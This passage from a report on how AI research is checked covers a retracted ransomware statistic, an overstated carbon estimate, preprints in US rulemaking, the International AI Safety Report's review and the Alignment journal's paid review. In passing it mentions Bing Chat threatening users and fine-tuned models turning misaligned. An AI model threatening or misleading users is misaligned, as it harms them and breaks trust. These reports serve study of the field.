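| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The ten groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,811, which is Siegel and colleagues' total for all recorded ransomware events. The 80.83% is therefore almost certainly eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, excluding all other ransomware groups, and it covers only 2024. The list of ten also labels Play and Medusa as AI-associated, but the calculation counts them as not using AI. If Siegel and colleagues had applied the label consistently, they would have attributed 100% of the attacks to AI.

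Their evidence for the labels was thin. They cited advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta. For Akira, they cited a web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025, which doesn't cover what the group did in 2024. They cited a security firm's report on a group's use of AI only for Funksec, whose 74 attacks are 2.6% of the total.

The claim that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks spread for months before anyone challenged it effectively. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) made the claim to members. In September, the trade journalist Sivesind assured readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that the statistic rested on comprehensive real-world data and was not theoretical.

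Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups named in the paper, wrote that it described, without evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that the CISA reports it cited never mentioned AI. *MIT releases, then quietly removes, nonsense AI cybersecurity paper*, a post of 3 November 2025 on the blog Pivot to AI, reproduces his criticism. Beaumont also pointed out that Safe Security sells an AI product and was using the paper to promote it. Siegel and colleagues had listed the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak as an example of an AI-powered attack. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped that outbreak, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

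Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* recounts that MIT Sloan removed the working paper, announced a revised version and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar quoted a defence that the paper did not assert a definitive global percentage. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's executive summary, which gives the 80% figure without any such limit.

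No referee had seen the paper. A referee might well have caught its main flaw by asking how the authors knew that an attack had used AI. Any reader who knew the field and checked the footnotes could have asked this without special data. People who repeated the figure may have thought such a check unnecessary because of MIT's name.

Criminals do use AI, and evidence for this has grown since, but the 80% figure has not turned out to be right. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild, but university researchers soon identified it as their own prototype, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. *Beyond the Hype*, published by the London defence institute RUSI in August 2026, argues that AI has improved ransomware without reinventing it, because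 criminals seldom change methods that still make money. Even in a recent case that used AI agents, a person chose the targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw each stage. In November 2026 the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools, carried out partly by humans and partly by an AI agent, as the first of its kind that it had investigated (Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*). Such attacks are only one form of AI use, which also includes AI-written phishing emails, but they would hardly be new to a large security firm in late 2026 if AI had been automating most attacks in 2024.

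Similar percentages have reappeared, now based on surveys. In a survey of 953 security professionals by Proofpoint (2026), a security company, 65% of organisations that had suffered ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (October 2026) is based on a report in which 84% of surveyed victims said attackers had used AI. Victims rarely see an attacker's tools, so these surveys mainly measure what victims believe. The CBS headline also presents a share of victims as a share of attacks.

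### The carbon cost of a model search

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) passed peer review at the computational linguistics conference ACL. Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy used to train several language models. Their most quoted figure was for neural architecture search, in which software tries out thousands of model designs and keeps the best. They estimated that Google's search for a model called the Evolved Transformer emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its manufacture.

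They had no energy records from Google, so they worked from what its researchers had published. The search had taken 979 million training steps in all. A large standard model of the time needed 84 hours for 300,000 steps on eight P100s, a graphics chip that Nvidia had released in 2016. That gives

(979,000,000 ÷ 300,000) × 84 = 274,120 hours.

Eight of these chips and their computer drew about 1.515 kilowatts. Strubell and colleagues multiplied the energy use by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overhead at an average data centre, which gives about 656,000 kilowatt-hours. They then multiplied this by the American average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

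Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's real emissions at 3.2 tonnes, so the estimate by Strubell and colleagues was 88 times too high. Google had used its own, more efficient chips in one of its more efficient data centres, which accounts for a factor of nearly 5. The remaining factor of almost 19 arose because Google had tested designs on a small model during the search, while Strubell and colleagues calculated emissions as if every step had used a large one.

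ACL's reviewers could not have known how much power Google's chips drew or how clean the electricity was, but they might have noticed the larger error. Strubell and colleagues reported that the search amounted to 274,120 hours on eight P100s, or 32,623 hours on one of Google's chips. Those figures would make the Google chip 67 times as fast as a P100, far more than the real difference. A reviewer who compared them would have had reason to ask whether both described the same computation, though the search was only one line in a paper about several models.

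The correction came from people with an interest in the answer. Most of them worked at Google, which rents out its chips and data centres, so the result suited their employer. Three of them (David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le) had also designed the search in question. Outsiders have to take the 3.2 tonnes on trust because they have no access to Google's records. But they can check the point about the small model against the published description of the search. That point explains most of the error, so the most important part of the correction is believable.

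The correction took 22 months to appear. By then the comparison with five cars had spread through the press, often as the emissions from training one model. Strubell and colleagues had never claimed that. In their own table, a single training run of the same large model emitted 192 pounds, about a three-thousandth of the figure for the architecture search.

More recent figures make the old estimate look too high for that search and too low for the largest models trained since. Patterson and colleagues estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in 2020. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2022) used the records of a model of similar size trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. It reports 24.7 tonnes from the electricity used for computation, or 50.5 tonnes including equipment manufacture and idle running. In 2024 Meta reported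 11,390 tonnes for training its Llama 3.1 models, based on the local electricity supply. That is 40 times the figure that Google had shown to be wrong for its search. Meta also reports zero under a different accounting method, because it buys renewable energy to match its use. Anyone quoting a carbon figure for AI therefore needs to state the model, the electricity source and the accounting method.

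### Scrutiny outside journals

The three claims differ most in what a checker needed in order to test them.

| Claim | Time to an effective public check | What the check required |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Under four months | Open code and data, and models that anyone could fine-tune |
| AI behind 80% of ransomware attacks | Nearly seven months | The paper itself and knowledge of the criminal groups |
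| Carbon cost of the model search | 22 months | Google's internal records, at least for an exact figure |

Emergent misalignment was easy to replicate because the original data were open. Other teams could change one thing and see whether the effect survived, which is how they learned that it did not depend on code. Replication is a stricter test than most peer review, because reviewers usually judge an experiment without rerunning it. But teams that fail to reproduce an effect have less reason to write up the attempt, so published replications probably make a result look more robust than it is.

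The ransomware paper was as open to checking as the emergent misalignment work, but it went longer without a public check. Anyone could have added up its table in April. Until the claim annoyed enough security professionals, though, nobody with both the right knowledge and a reason to spend an evening checking seems to have done so publicly. Refuting a claim attracts attention if the claim is famous but almost none if it is obscure, and confirming an obscure claim attracts even less.

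The founders of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on aligning AI with human intentions, make the same complaint about forums, preprints and company reports. They say a few papers attract deep scrutiny online, while nearly everything else lacks deep expert review. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are promoting a new journal, but it is hard to doubt given the volume of research. Silva counted more than a thousand safety papers in 2025, excluding preprints and forum posts. Emergent misalignment had 72 citations within about seven months and drew teams from several of the largest AI companies. Most papers get far less attention, and a reader who finds no criticism of one usually can't tell whether it survived scrutiny or never received any.

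Wide discussion and links to well-known economists do little to verify a paper whose data are closed. In late 2024 an economics student at MIT released a paper reporting that an AI tool had made scientists at a large company much more productive. Economists discussed it widely, though no refereed journal had published it. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the student thanked in a footnote, later said that they had developed concerns about its validity and taken them to the university. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the university began a confidential review in early February 2025 and then announced that it had no confidence in the data. Outside readers could examine the paper's argument but could not check whether the company's records existed. The footnote probably reassured many of them, but it showed only that the student had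 talked to the two economists and did not indicate that either had seen the data.

Some corrections depend on particular people noticing the error. ESET's mistaken discovery was cleared up quickly because the prototype's makers recognised their own work, while the carbon estimate stood until the people who had run the search corrected it. Company research on its own models is often hard to check for a similar reason, because outsiders depend on the company for access. Anyone who has downloaded one of the Qwen models can repeat the emergent misalignment experiment for years, but researchers can fine-tune GPT-4o, the model behind the original 20%, only while OpenAI offers the service.

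## How governments use unreviewed AI research

Officials who write AI rules often have to act before the available research has been peer reviewed, replicated or corrected. In 2021 President Biden issued a memorandum telling American agencies to base their decisions on the best available science. President Trump withdrew it in 2025 and ordered agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that both administrations made evidence the standard despite their opposing views on regulation, and then examine what evidence agencies receive.

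### Public comments on American rules

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it generally has to publish the draft, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments earlier, while they are still gathering information. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 such proceedings on AI at ten agencies. Each proceeding had led to a government response, such as a guidance document or a report. They dropped 10,452 comments under two pages long, most of them from individuals, as well as copies from mass campaigns and files without usable text. The remaining 2,664 are mostly longer submissions from organisations.

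A language model then extracted the citations. Tran and colleagues compared its output with 101 comments they had annotated by hand, and about four in five of the extracted citations matched theirs.

| Type of source cited | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news and company blogs | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government documents | 5,095 | 19% |
| Laws and court decisions | 1,678 | 6% |
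| Total | 26,540 | |

For research articles, they compared the date of the comment with the date a journal or conference published the article. A March 2025 comment citing the emergent misalignment paper would count as citing a preprint, and an August 2025 comment would count as citing peer-reviewed work, because ICML published the paper in July. A hand check of 180 papers confirmed the label for 169.

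Preprints received 1,867 of 4,451 citations, or 41.9%. The table lists about 900 more research citations, whose status Tran and colleagues presumably could not establish. Depending on how many of those were to preprints, the share could be anywhere from 35% to 52%.

Commenters cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of these (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The other 520 did not necessarily fail review, since some were probably too recent to have a decision and some authors never submit their preprints. Tran and colleagues cite a publication rate of up to 66% for computer science preprints in general and attribute the gap to the delay in getting a decision. Agency staff reading a comment could not have known which preprints would later pass review, and later acceptance does not prove that the cited version was correct.

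Tran and colleagues also applied the label "peer-reviewed" generously, counting an article as reviewed if a commenter's reference named a journal or conference. Under that rule, an article chosen by law students or published in a Hindawi special issue would count. They say they use peer review only to show how early research reaches policymakers, not as a measure of quality.

Websites may be a larger unreviewed source than preprints. Only 2,584 citations, about a tenth of the total, went to articles labeled as peer-reviewed. Some of the rest went to sources that don't need peer review, such as statutes. But more than half of all citations went to websites, and Tran and colleagues do not know what most of those contain. An official who distrusted preprints and relied on websites instead would often be using material that had received less checking.

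The share of preprints ranged from 26.4% in comments from trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% in those from civil society groups. These differences were no longer statistically significant after adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented more than once. Comments from businesses contained less than half as many citations as comments of the same length from universities or civil society groups. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

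None of this shows what agencies did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues did not record why a commenter cited a source, so a preprint cited as an example of bad research counts the same as one cited as proof. They also could not measure influence, because many of the proceedings never produced a regulation. They report a separate analysis of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

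Governments also cite preprints directly. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, give as examples the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards agency NIST, and South Korea's AI ethics guidelines. They describe the European Union as relying more on peer-reviewed work in its regulatory texts. However, they measured how often 13,462 academic papers on AI and policy cite arXiv, and did not count citations in government documents.

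### How experts review the International AI Safety Report

Governments can also commission a synthesis, so that officials don't have to judge each study themselves. The best-known synthesis on AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, which world leaders requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. It covers the newest risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and makes no policy recommendations. It is meant to help officials with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

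Unreviewed work is a large part of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report series. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) notes that the series does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. The experts who write the reports choose sources for their originality, their impact, and their openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. Many references in the 2026 edition are to preprints or companies' reports on their own models.

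More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and the writers then put together a single draft for three groups of reviewers:

- an advisory panel of experts whom more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated
- 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu
- representatives of 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI

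The International AI Safety Report had more reviewers than any single paper gets, but they could only comment, whereas conference reviewers can recommend rejection. The report's writers decided which comments to act on, and Yoshua Bengio took final responsibility. This made it harder for a government or company to have an unwelcome finding removed, but it also meant that no outside reviewer could block publication over an error.

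Reviewers of a synthesis also look for different errors, and they are better at catching omissions and exaggeration than errors inside the cited studies. Suppose the Safety Report had cited the hypothetical dosing paper and its 8% error rate. An expert reviewer would object if the text claimed that chatbots get 8% of all medical questions dangerously wrong, or if it ignored a later study with a much lower figure. But no reviewer would regrade the chatbot's answers, so a grading mistake would pass through every stage of review.

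Bengio and colleagues state their confidence mostly in ordinary words. They describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, and say that evidence on some risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They report both views where experts disagree, for example on whether automation will reduce employment. Each section also lists gaps in the evidence. They present four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

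The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, assigns a numerical range to each term it uses for likelihood. The Safety Report does not, so two ministers could take "plausible" to mean very different odds. A numerical scale would be hard to apply to some AI risks, though, because nobody has the data to justify a number.

The reference list's one explicit warning is an asterisk on "industry-affiliated" work, meaning work that a for-profit AI company published or that has more than half of its authors at such a company. Some company papers have no asterisk. DeepSeek's staff wrote the *Nature* paper on its R1 model, and OpenAI's staff wrote a well-known 2022 NeurIPS paper on training models with human feedback, but neither is marked. An Anthropic preprint from the same year on the same kind of training is marked. The asterisk seems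 to be dropped once a journal or conference accepts the work. Acceptance may make a result more credible, but it does not remove the company's interest in it, so a reader who assumes every unmarked reference is independent of industry will be wrong about some of the most influential ones.

### Company reports as evidence

Some of the Safety Report's main findings depend on what companies disclose. Bengio and colleagues write that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also cite companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Outsiders would struggle to produce either finding because they lack records of who misused a model, and few can test one before release.

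A company's report is more believable when the finding is inconvenient for the company. A company that admits its model might help someone build a weapon invites regulation, although it also advertises the model's capabilities. The larger problem is the findings that companies do not report.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies with 795 from six American universities, all published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of their papers covered subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities like copyright infringement.

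The universities hardly did better, at 6%, so companies' commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues argue that university researchers lack the data, because only the companies can see how people use a deployed model. The companies' own analyses can also be partial. Anthropic's Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations with Claude, covered people using its app but not businesses that connect to the model through their own software. The percentages are rough because Strauss and colleagues identified papers on these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They also left out system cards, which companies publish alongside new models and the Safety Report often cites.

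Company research also has more influence than its volume suggests. Across all research on generative AI, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions, the companies had 1,527 papers and about 120,000 citations, while the universities had 3,578 papers and about 79,000 citations. An official who starts with the most cited work will therefore read a lot of research by the firms that a rule would affect.

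### How much evidence a rule needs

In a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

The best argument for this position is that laws are hard to undo. A licensing system or a ban on releasing certain models would change who can build AI and create agencies and firms with a stake in keeping it. Early findings change much faster. A law based on the 80% ransomware figure, for example, would probably have outlasted the figure. A strict standard also protects the credibility of later rules, because opponents can use one discredited justification against the next proposal.

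This position implies that a government may use an unreviewed finding to decide what to investigate, but should not base a costly and lasting rule on that finding alone. Independent replications of a preprint can also meet the standard, so the position does not require peer review.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, patched Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily test whether models make openly hostile statements about a group of people and train them to stop, but the trained models still associate different groups with different words and ideas. Unprecedented disasters leave no data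 until they happen, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after nine successful missions.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more evidence. They also report that the 2024 article omitted the company ties of five of its 17 authors, one of them a vice-president at Meta. The article later added a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have had the details, but the argument that laws are hard to undo does not depend on who makes it.

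Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. Process rules might require a company to register its largest models, assess their risks or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each met one.

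On this view, insisting on peer-reviewed proof would make the skew worse. Referees can judge only submitted papers, and nobody can submit a paper about an incident that a company has kept secret. An unreviewed report of a failure would justify asking a developer for its records, since the request is useful even if the report turns out to be false.

The weak point is the assumption that process rules are a light burden. Registering a model is mostly paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled people and access to the system, so a false alarm that triggers one wastes their time. Evidence can also be skewed towards overstating risk. The security company whose staff helped write the ransomware paper stood to gain if people overestimated the threat. A government that acts readily on unreviewed warnings would need to ask who profits from them, just as Casper and colleagues ask who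 profits from delay.

The two sides have moved closer together. In July 2025 all 17 original authors and three others published a new version of the article in *Science*. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) write that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that expert disagreement about a risk can prompt officials to speed up research. Bommasani and Casper were also in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report.

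Suppose a preprint reports that a new model gives novices real help in growing a dangerous virus. Both sides could support requiring the developer to disclose its own test results, but they would be more likely to disagree about barring the model's release. Bommasani and colleagues' standard would require stronger evidence first, whereas Casper and colleagues see missing evidence as a reason to wait that other considerations can outweigh. The decision to bar release depends less on whether the preprint has passed review than on how bad the harm would be, how long a better study would take, and whether the government could later lift the rule.

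### Should NeurIPS lead a scientific consensus?

More evidence doesn't settle a question if experts interpret it differently. Bommasani distinguishes producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He considers the Safety Report the best synthesis available, but argues that no institution is responsible for forming consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS should take on the job. NeurIPS has the reputation to do so, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

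One proposed model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, and working groups try to reach agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe the disagreement in the text. Governments then edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS begin with cheap pilots: a standing working group, a one-year track for papers that try to build consensus, and conference debates with surveys of researchers' views before and after. He would start with technical questions that actual rules depend on, such as which tests of a model regulators should trust and how to decide which models a law covers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and researchers still dispute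 whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

Bommasani expects many at NeurIPS to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he has chosen questions that depend more on scientific expertise than on ideology. He expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, researchers have largely accepted that openly released models should be judged by the risk they add, even though they dispute how large that risk is.

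Bommasani's answer on industry influence is less convincing. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for funding and that industry is well represented in its leadership, but he thinks the conference can manage the problem much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing. Those rules keep people with a stake in a paper away from it. They are harder to apply when the companies a policy would regulate help pay for the conference.

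Consensus also has a drawback that would matter more for AI than for many subjects. Critics of the IPCC say it favours expected outcomes that scientists can agree on and plays down extreme ones. Bommasani concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus statement could therefore offer the least guidance on the dangers that governments find hardest to judge, and officials might wrongly take the lack of guidance as a sign that those dangers are small.

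It is also unclear who should host the process. *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, which Stanford's AI institute published to summarize the *Science* article, suggests that policymakers could create the settings in which researchers try to reach consensus. Bommasani wrote his proposal before the United Nations formed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is modeled on the IPCC. He left the panel out of his comparison because its function was still unclear and American opposition might weaken it. But he warns that parallel attempts at consensus can fragment a field. If the UN panel takes on this role, that would be a reason not to start a second process at NeurIPS.

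## The Alignment journal's plan for paid, published review

Any consensus on AI policy depends on individual papers, which someone has to check first. The founders of the Alignment journal hope to improve the review of alignment research by paying for reviews and publishing a summary of the reviewers' findings.

### Who runs it and what it accepts

The two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, are leading the launch of the Alignment journal. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review and no published ones. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three.

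Eight senior editors are responsible for decisions about papers. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The founders expect to charge neither authors nor readers.

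The Alignment journal published a narrow scope in September. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if the model or dataset behind it disappeared, such as a theorem or an argument precise enough to be proved wrong. Editors will reject benchmark papers without review, as well as measurements of model behaviour that offer no conceptual advance. For now they are unlikely to consider work on governance, which probably rules out the dosing paper, the liability article and the ransomware study. The emergent misalignment paper might have qualified, because the editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models.

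Accepted papers must be correct, insightful and valuable to at least some alignment researchers. To count as correct, a paper must make claims that deserve belief and state serious caveats with appropriate prominence, for example in the abstract. The journal asks its reviewers more directly than ICLR does to check whether claims are true.

### What the founders think is wrong with other venues

The founders of the Alignment journal argue that no existing venue suits alignment research. In their view, traditional journals are slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with the field. Machine learning conferences are faster, but they use a restricted pool of rushed, weakly motivated reviewers and favour short-term capability gains over understanding. Workshops filter poorly, cost a lot to attend and offer no formal publication. Forums are fast, but their scrutiny is uneven.

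The evidence from NeurIPS and ICLR supports the complaint about conference reviewing, at least on consistency. The complaint about speed is harder to accept from this team. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 post about the journal's forerunner, reports that nine papers from a 2024 alignment conference took more than eight months to appear. The organisers had assigned each submitting author two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Several features of the new journal are meant to avoid these problems.

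### How the review would work

The founders suggest paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, to persuade experts to read closely and report on time. One proposed schedule starts at $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices. An excellent report doubles that amount. Reviewers also earn $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and one of them can earn $300 for writing the public summary. For a 20-page paper this gives:

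| | Ordinary report, one week early | Excellent report, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base fee | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Summary | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Whether a reviewer earns more for quality or for speed depends on the paper's length. For a nine-page paper, the NeurIPS limit, the base fee is $280. A reviewer would earn an extra $280 for an excellent report but an extra $300 for an ordinary one sent three weeks early, so hurrying on a short paper can bring in slightly more than reading it carefully. The founders call the fee schedule a starting point and expect to adjust it.

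The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", is meant to preserve expert work that is wasted when a venue reduces several reports to a single accept-or-reject decision. One reviewer writes about 150 to 500 words on an accepted paper's contributions and weaknesses and who should read it. The reviewer should also warn readers if the authors have not shared their code or data. In the founders' trial, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions and that its proofs might disappoint readers hoping for new mathematics. A policymaker could use such a warning without reading the proofs.

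Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the reviewers can't agree on the wording. This gives an editor who wants to publish a paper a reason to soften criticism. Rejected papers get no summary, although every submission must already be on a preprint server. A reader who finds a rejected preprint may never learn what the reviewers found unless the authors release the discussion or a reviewer posts comments separately.

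To find better-matched reviewers, the journal lists each paper under review and lets anyone nominate themselves or a colleague. The editor decides whom to invite and will normally accept no more than one reviewer suggested by the authors. The founders also use language models to search for candidates. Standard matching tools rely heavily on citations, so they can miss the link between two groups that study the same problem under different names. A language model might find that link, and reviewers from neighbouring fields would help with papers that no single specialist can judge. Self-nomination could attract an author's friends or rivals, so it works only if editors check for connections between reviewers and authors.

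Reviewers know the authors' names, but authors don't learn the reviewers' names during the review, and the discussion is confidential. This protects reviewers from the kind of harassment that followed the ICLR leak. If a paper is accepted, the journal normally names its reviewers, which gives them credit for good work and makes careless reviewing riskier. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous.

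Linking rewards to acceptance creates a problem that the founders do not discuss. They pay for both positive and negative reports, but only reviewers of accepted papers can earn the $300 for a summary or get public credit. A reviewer who is unsure about a paper therefore has a small financial reason to recommend it and a larger professional one. The journal could remove much of the financial reason by also paying for summaries of the reviews of rejected papers, even if the authors kept those summaries private.

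The final mechanism is an AI-produced report. In a later post, the Alignment journal's founders say reviewers may use any AI tools if they disclose this and take responsibility for what they submit. After reviewers send their own first report, the journal expects to give them one from a specialised service such as Refine, which costs $30 to $50 per paper. The delay is meant to stop reviewers from building their opinions around the AI's. The AI reports should help most with errors that an expert can confirm quickly, where AI assistance has done best in conference trials. The founders know of no independent, systematic comparison of the services with each other or with human reviewers.

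### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders tried paying reviewers and using reviewer abstracts for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on alignment. They offered $200 for a useful report, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for an abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reports at about $300 each, so with the abstract, reviewing a paper cost about $850.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The founders suggest that payment should perhaps depend on the whole exchange, though they note conference deadlines may also have sped up the first reports. Authors and reviewers argued very little over the abstracts. That could mean the abstracts were fair, or that reviewers avoided saying anything authors would dispute.

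The trial did not measure whether payment improved reviewing. It had no unpaid comparison group, and nobody planted errors to see how many of them reviewers would find. The organisers had also changed other things since the first issue, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to payment. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers.

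The average fee also raises doubts about how strictly editors would grade reports. If every report was at least useful, an average of $300 means that half were excellent, although the original plan reserved the higher rate for unusually excellent reviews. Either the reviewers were very good or the standard was lenient. Under the new schedule, which can pay $500 for an excellent report, a lenient standard would cost more and give reviewers less reason to work harder.

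### What payment has achieved elsewhere

A trial at a medical journal provides better evidence. Cotton and colleagues offered some invited reviewers $250 and others nothing (results discussed in NeuroDojo, 2025).

| | No payment | $250 offered |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 301 | 414 |
| Completed reviews | 127 (42%) | 206 (50%) |
| Median time to complete | 12 days | 11 days |
| Median quality score out of 100 | 75 | 75 |

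Payment raised the completion rate by about eight percentage points, although the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 1.84, barely excludes no effect. The journal would also have had to pay the many reviewers who would have reviewed for free. Without payment, 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews instead of 206. Paying $250 for all 206 costs $51,500, or roughly $1,600 for each of the 31 additional reviews. For an editor who wants three reports, payment mainly saves one invitation per paper, reducing the number needed from about seven to six.

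The trial found no difference in quality, but its measure of quality was weak. NeuroDojo points out that editors left about a third of the reviews ungraded. An editor's score also doesn't show how many errors a reviewer caught. The Alignment journal would pay more than twice as much and, unlike the trial, reward quality directly. Its payments might therefore have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that yet.

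In *ECR Asks*, Wilson (2026) interviews Daniel Gorelick, the editor-in-chief of *Biology Open*. Gorelick has reported on Fast & Fair, the journal's pilot of paid review, and presents it as a demonstration that such a scheme is feasible. Judging whether payment improves the reports would require comparing them with unpaid reviewers' reports on similar papers.

Cost is a more serious obstacle for large venues. Cotton and colleagues estimate that a journal paying $250 per review would spend $750,000 a year on 1,000 submissions with three reviewers each. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review* (2021) warns that publishers would need new systems to handle hundreds of thousands of small payments and would pass the costs on through higher prices. The Alignment journal avoids both problems for now because it has few papers and relies on donors. Its founders consider an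 average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At $3,000 per paper, reviewing the 40,458 papers at ICLR 2027 would cost about $121 million. At the ODYSSEY rate, it would still cost $34 million.

### Objections to the plan

Paying for work that people do out of duty can make them less willing to do it. The founders cite an Israeli study in which day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. Reviewers might similarly treat a fee as their only reason for reviewing and stop when the money no longer seems worth it. In the medical trial, payment increased the number of completed reviews, so this effect did not outweigh the incentive there, but the trial could not show whether the same people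 became less willing to review for journals that do not pay. That would matter for the rest of the field, since a small journal that pays well could take reviewers from conferences that already struggle to find enough.

Another argument for paying reviewers is that unpaid reviewing is unfair. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* cites a survey in which economists spent an average of 12 working days a year refereeing, while the busiest tenth spent 25 or more. Payment would compensate the people who do the most refereeing, though it might also bring them more invitations.

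The founders acknowledge that editors who control the money have a conflict of interest. An editor could grade a friend's report as excellent, and reviewers who disagree with a grade may suspect that the editor disliked their verdict on the paper. The founders suggest that fellow reviewers could help grade reports, but they may also be the reviewer's friends. Outsiders can check the published summaries, but these cover only accepted papers.

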